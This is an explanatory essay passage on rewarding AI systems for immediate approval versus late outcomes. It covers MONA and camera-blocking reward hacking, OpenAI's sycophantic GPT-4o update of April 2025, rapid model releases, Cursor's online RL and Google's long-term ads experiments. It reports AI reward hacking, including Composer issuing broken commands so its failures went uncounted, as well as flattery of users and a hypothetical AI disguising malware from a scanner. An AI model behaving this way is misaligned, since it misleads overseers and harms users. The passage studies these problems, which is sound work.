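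The loss depends on how good the overseer's foresight is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect foresight, MONA finds the best possible policy. If the approval correctly states how well an expert would do after each action, the AI will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it compares all the possible next actions, and the expert may not choose the best one. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in the camera task, the agent often had to look further ahead to solve it, but if it looked too far ahead, it blocked the camera again. With moderate errors, it still did the task properly at some intermediate distances.

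Real overseers would have to learn foresight. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed from the published data that an agent given ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5% of the time, and that an agent trained using MONA with a perfect overseer never did. It then tested overseers that had learned what to approve of. With the best of these, the agent never cheated, but it did what the researchers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. The trials were small, and the agent may not have trained for long enough. Even so, the low success rate on such a simple task gives some support to Ngo's view that foresight is the hard part.

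Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They think developers can still catch most reward hacking and change the reward. Like Byrnes, they expect this approach to become unreliable, because it works only if people notice the problem, can find a fix, can still replace the system and do all this before the system causes serious harm. They also warn against training a system to satisfy a weak monitor. For example, an AI rewarded for making money might start sending malicious software. If it were penalised when a scanner detected the software, ordinary training could teach it to disguise the code.

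With MONA, an overseer could score each decision on the day the AI made it, so the shop company could train the AI every day without waiting for any shop to finish. The AI would also gain nothing from plans that depended on misleading the company later. But the overseer might share the company's mistaken belief that free first orders build a loyal customer base, and the AI's training would not use the results that could correct this belief.

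The company could retrain the overseer every six months on how the shops had done. The AI's reward would then depend on real outcomes again, with a six-month delay. But if some shops had appeared to succeed by hiding their debts, the overseer might learn to approve of the early steps that made this possible.

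## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and the pressure to release quickly

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong and reporters later interviewed dozens of its employees.

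OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had good reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes in the update weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

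A modest change in how much each reward signal counts can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the reward, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the good evaluation and A/B test results,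 despite the testers' concerns.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between replies, and how much they used the model, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not that the model's advice was good.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

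*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### People who kept coming back

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), found that OpenAI had made many candidate versions of the update. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH praised people too readily and did too much to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway.

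OpenAI's argument for tracking return visits is that people come back to things they find useful. This is often true, and a visit the next day is a later and less superficial sign than a click, but in this case the two signals agreed. A returning user is counted the same way whether ChatGPT helped them with a tax form or keeps calling them a genius. Repeat listening was less of a problem for Spotify, because a podcast mostly serves its purpose if people keep choosing to hear it.

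OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG. It was also too flattering, though less so, as Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, implied when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI took four or five days to remove flattery so obvious that users mocked it, but GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

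Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. For some people the effects lasted weeks or months. Michigan Public (2026) describes a group where people share such experiences. The experiences have in common hours of conversation with a chatbot that continually affirms the user.

These cases can't show how many crises the flattery caused, because nobody knows how the same people would have fared with a blunter chatbot. Similarly, in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but unhappy people may use it more.

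Random assignment would solve this, and OpenAI had more than enough users for it. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. If a new version raised that rate by half, to 0.105%, two groups of about 115,000 users each would reliably reveal the difference, by the formula used for comparing shops. Each group would be around 0.02% of ChatGPT's weekly users. But OpenAI would have to check for those signs and run the test long enough for them to appear, and in early 2025 it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

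### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes would probably have stopped HH, because the expert testers' doubts would have carried more weight. But none of the improvements listed in the second account involves following users for months, so it's unclear how OpenAI would measure the long-term satisfaction it had promised to reward. Satisfaction is also a form of approval, even when people report it later.

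Some evidence suggests that OpenAI got better at catching problems that show up quickly. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, in June 2025 after less than a week because automatic monitoring had detected more flagged content. GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Researchers who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at recognising mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

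The safer model, GPT-5, had a commercial downside. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new version wasn't connecting with users. One of the goals he circulated was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI has kept adjusting ChatGPT in both directions since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 it added guidance against language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. In January 2026 it made the default personality more conversational, and it cut the time one model spent thinking because users preferred faster answers. In March it reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI doesn't explain where these phrases came from, but a reward for keeping people in conversation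 would encourage them.

### Two months between models

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new leading model about every two months in 2026. The table covers OpenAI's main models and Anthropic's Opus models. Most of the dates come from the companies' notes, including Anthropic's *Release notes*. The GPT-5.5 date comes from Goldman's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra date comes from Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

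| OpenAI model | Released in 2026 | Days since previous | Anthropic model | Released in 2026 | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | | Opus 4.6 | 5 February | |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 | Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 77 | Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 | Opus 5 | 24 July | 57 |
| | | | Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 60 |

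The average gap between releases is 61 days for OpenAI and 57 for Anthropic. Anthropic also released two models in its more powerful Fable line during this period, and including them shortens its average gap to 38 days.

Thumbs-up ratings arrive within seconds and A/B tests usually take days or weeks, so a company can use both before it releases its next model. Changes in a person's beliefs, health or relationships can take months. If OpenAI waited six months to see how the users of one model were doing, the results would describe a model about three releases old.

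The model might not be available by then. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on 23 December, 167 days after its release, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. If a user opened a shop on its advice on release day, the model would be retired 13 days before the shop had been open for 180 days.

Goldman attributes the pace of releases to fierce competition for business customers. A company that held back each model for six months would be selling one that its rivals had already surpassed several times. Waiting also has a downside for users, because new models fix old faults as well as introduce new ones. If OpenAI had tested GPT-5 for another six months, people would have kept using GPT-4o during that time.

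### Learning from the Tab key

The coding-software company Cursor's Tab model, mentioned earlier, shows how useful fast feedback can be. It suggests edits that programmers accept by pressing the Tab key. Most AI companies release a new model every few months, but *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes releasing new versions of Tab throughout the day and training on how programmers respond.

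The simplest version of their reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This trains it to suggest nothing when the programmer's intent is unclear. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

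Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. That would allow at least 8,760 learning rounds in two years, compared with four for the company with the online shops. The model receives 400 million requests a day, so each round draws on at least 25 million. Speed matters because this training method requires data from the current version of the model.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of work, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The company didn't need any late outcomes to achieve this improvement.

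Approval works well here partly because programmers usually know what they were about to type and lose only a moment on a bad suggestion. But pressing Tab shows only that the programmer accepted the code, not what happens to it afterwards. The programmer may delete it an hour later, someone may find a security hole in it after a year, or a colleague may have to rewrite it when the program grows. Training a model only on acceptance does nothing to discourage code that looks right but causes trouble later.

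Cursor has moved a little further in this direction with Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release an improved version every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. An edit remaining in the code is a better sign than a user accepting it, but Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour, too soon to show whether the code will be rewritten the following year.

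Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the agent tried to use a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting. At another point it started asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

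Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get things done. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly when it's wrong. But the people who tested HH were also real users, and they liked it. Cursor is adapting its training because it expects agents to work for longer before returning to the user, which would make feedback rarer but more informative.

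### Google waits three months

Companies do wait for late outcomes when their own revenue depends on them. Google can earn more in the short run by showing more adverts beside its search results, but people who see too many poor adverts learn to ignore them, a habit called ads blindness. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes how Google set out to measure it.

It is hard to separate what users have learned from the immediate effect of the change. If Google shows one group more adverts for three months, the group's clicks will differ partly because the page is different. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, solve this by showing both groups the same adverts after the three months. Suppose the comparison group then clicks on 10% of adverts and the group that had seen more adverts clicks on 9.4%. The pages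 are now identical, so the 6% drop must come from what that group learned.

This method gives no result until the treatment ends. Google therefore added a third group, made up each day of different people who normally saw the usual adverts and were shown the altered page for that day only. They saw the same page as the long-term group but had no time to learn from it, so comparing the two showed how much the long-term group had learned so far.

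For ten changes to Google's adverts, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

learned change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt)),

where k sets the speed of learning and was about the same for all ten. If half the effect appeared in the first 30 days, for instance, 87.5% would have appeared by day 90. An experiment of three months could then capture most of the effect even if users went on learning for longer.

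Users' learned responses can reverse the result of a short test. Suppose extra adverts raise revenue by 4% at once, but users gradually become 6% less willing to click. Revenue ends up at 1.04 × 0.94 = 0.978 of its original level, a loss of about 2%, though a test of a few days would have shown a gain.

In 2011 Google acted on its findings by changing the formula that ranks adverts to include the long-term effect of showing each one, which gave more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say that both users and the business benefited. To avoid waiting three months for every decision, they built a model that predicted the long-term effect from early measures of advert quality. Each study supplied only one data point for this model, so Google had little data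 to build it with.

Other companies have run similar experiments. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, studied how members' behaviour changed over time with different adverts. Pandora assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of audio advertising for 21 months. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, found that these listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of adverts as a month-long experiment would have suggested. By the end, those who heard more adverts were listening for fewer hours, and more of them had stopped listening altogether.

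These experiments show that large internet companies have the patience and technical skill to measure late outcomes. But Google loses money when people ignore adverts, and Pandora loses money when listeners leave, so both had a reason to wait. By contrast, HH brought people back more often, and any later harm fell on the users and their families. Google's advertising system also changes slowly enough for a three-month result to remain useful, whereas three months is longer than any gap between models in the table above.

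### Making late harm matter to the company

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. They also report that after one family sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It later introduced alerts for parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves. OpenAI had been working on safety before the suit, so the timing doesn't show how much difference the suit made.

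Whether liability makes a company wait depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose releasing an update now, instead of testing it for three months, would earn an extra $50 million but do $400 million of harm. A company that expected to pay for a tenth of the harm, or $40 million, would still expect to gain $10 million by releasing now. If it expected to pay for a quarter, or $100 million, it would do better to wait.

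It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular person's breakdown, for the same reason that individual doctors couldn't tell which deaths the heart drugs had caused. A long experiment could provide that proof, so companies might be reluctant to run one. Lawsuits are also slow, and the company may have replaced the model several times before a court decides.

Regulation could remove the competitive disadvantage of waiting, because rivals would have to wait too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April 2025 update identifies areas that may need further scrutiny or oversight. If regulators required only offline evaluations and a short A/B test, HH might well have passed. A rule requiring six months of results would catch harms that take longer to appear, but it would also delay improvements such as those in GPT-5.

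A long-running comparison group would let a company learn about late effects without delaying its releases. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook keep some users out of all their experiments to measure the experiments' combined long-term effect. Since 2013, Facebook has shown no adverts to a random 0.5% of its users. When researchers surveyed more than 53,000 people in 2022, they found no evidence that those who saw adverts valued Facebook less than those who didn't. Such a comparison can therefore provide evidence in favour of a company's product as well as against it.

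An AI company could do something similar by keeping a random 0.5% of users on an older model for six months. For ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, that would be 4 million people. Comparing them with 4 million users of the new model could reveal a rise from 0.07% to about 0.075% in the share of users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. The result would come too late for the new model's first users, but the company could use it to correct the reward for later models.

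People who choose to stay with an old model can't serve as this group. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of users still used it daily, and many objected to the colder personality of its replacement (Fortune, 2026). They had stayed because they were attached to it, so they probably differed from other users in ways that would also affect their health and relationships.

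The company would have to pay to keep old models running, and the people in the group would miss out on improvements. The company would also have to let them switch if the old model turned out to be harmful. For example, it would have been wrong for OpenAI to keep 4 million people on HH for six months to find out how constant flattery affected them.
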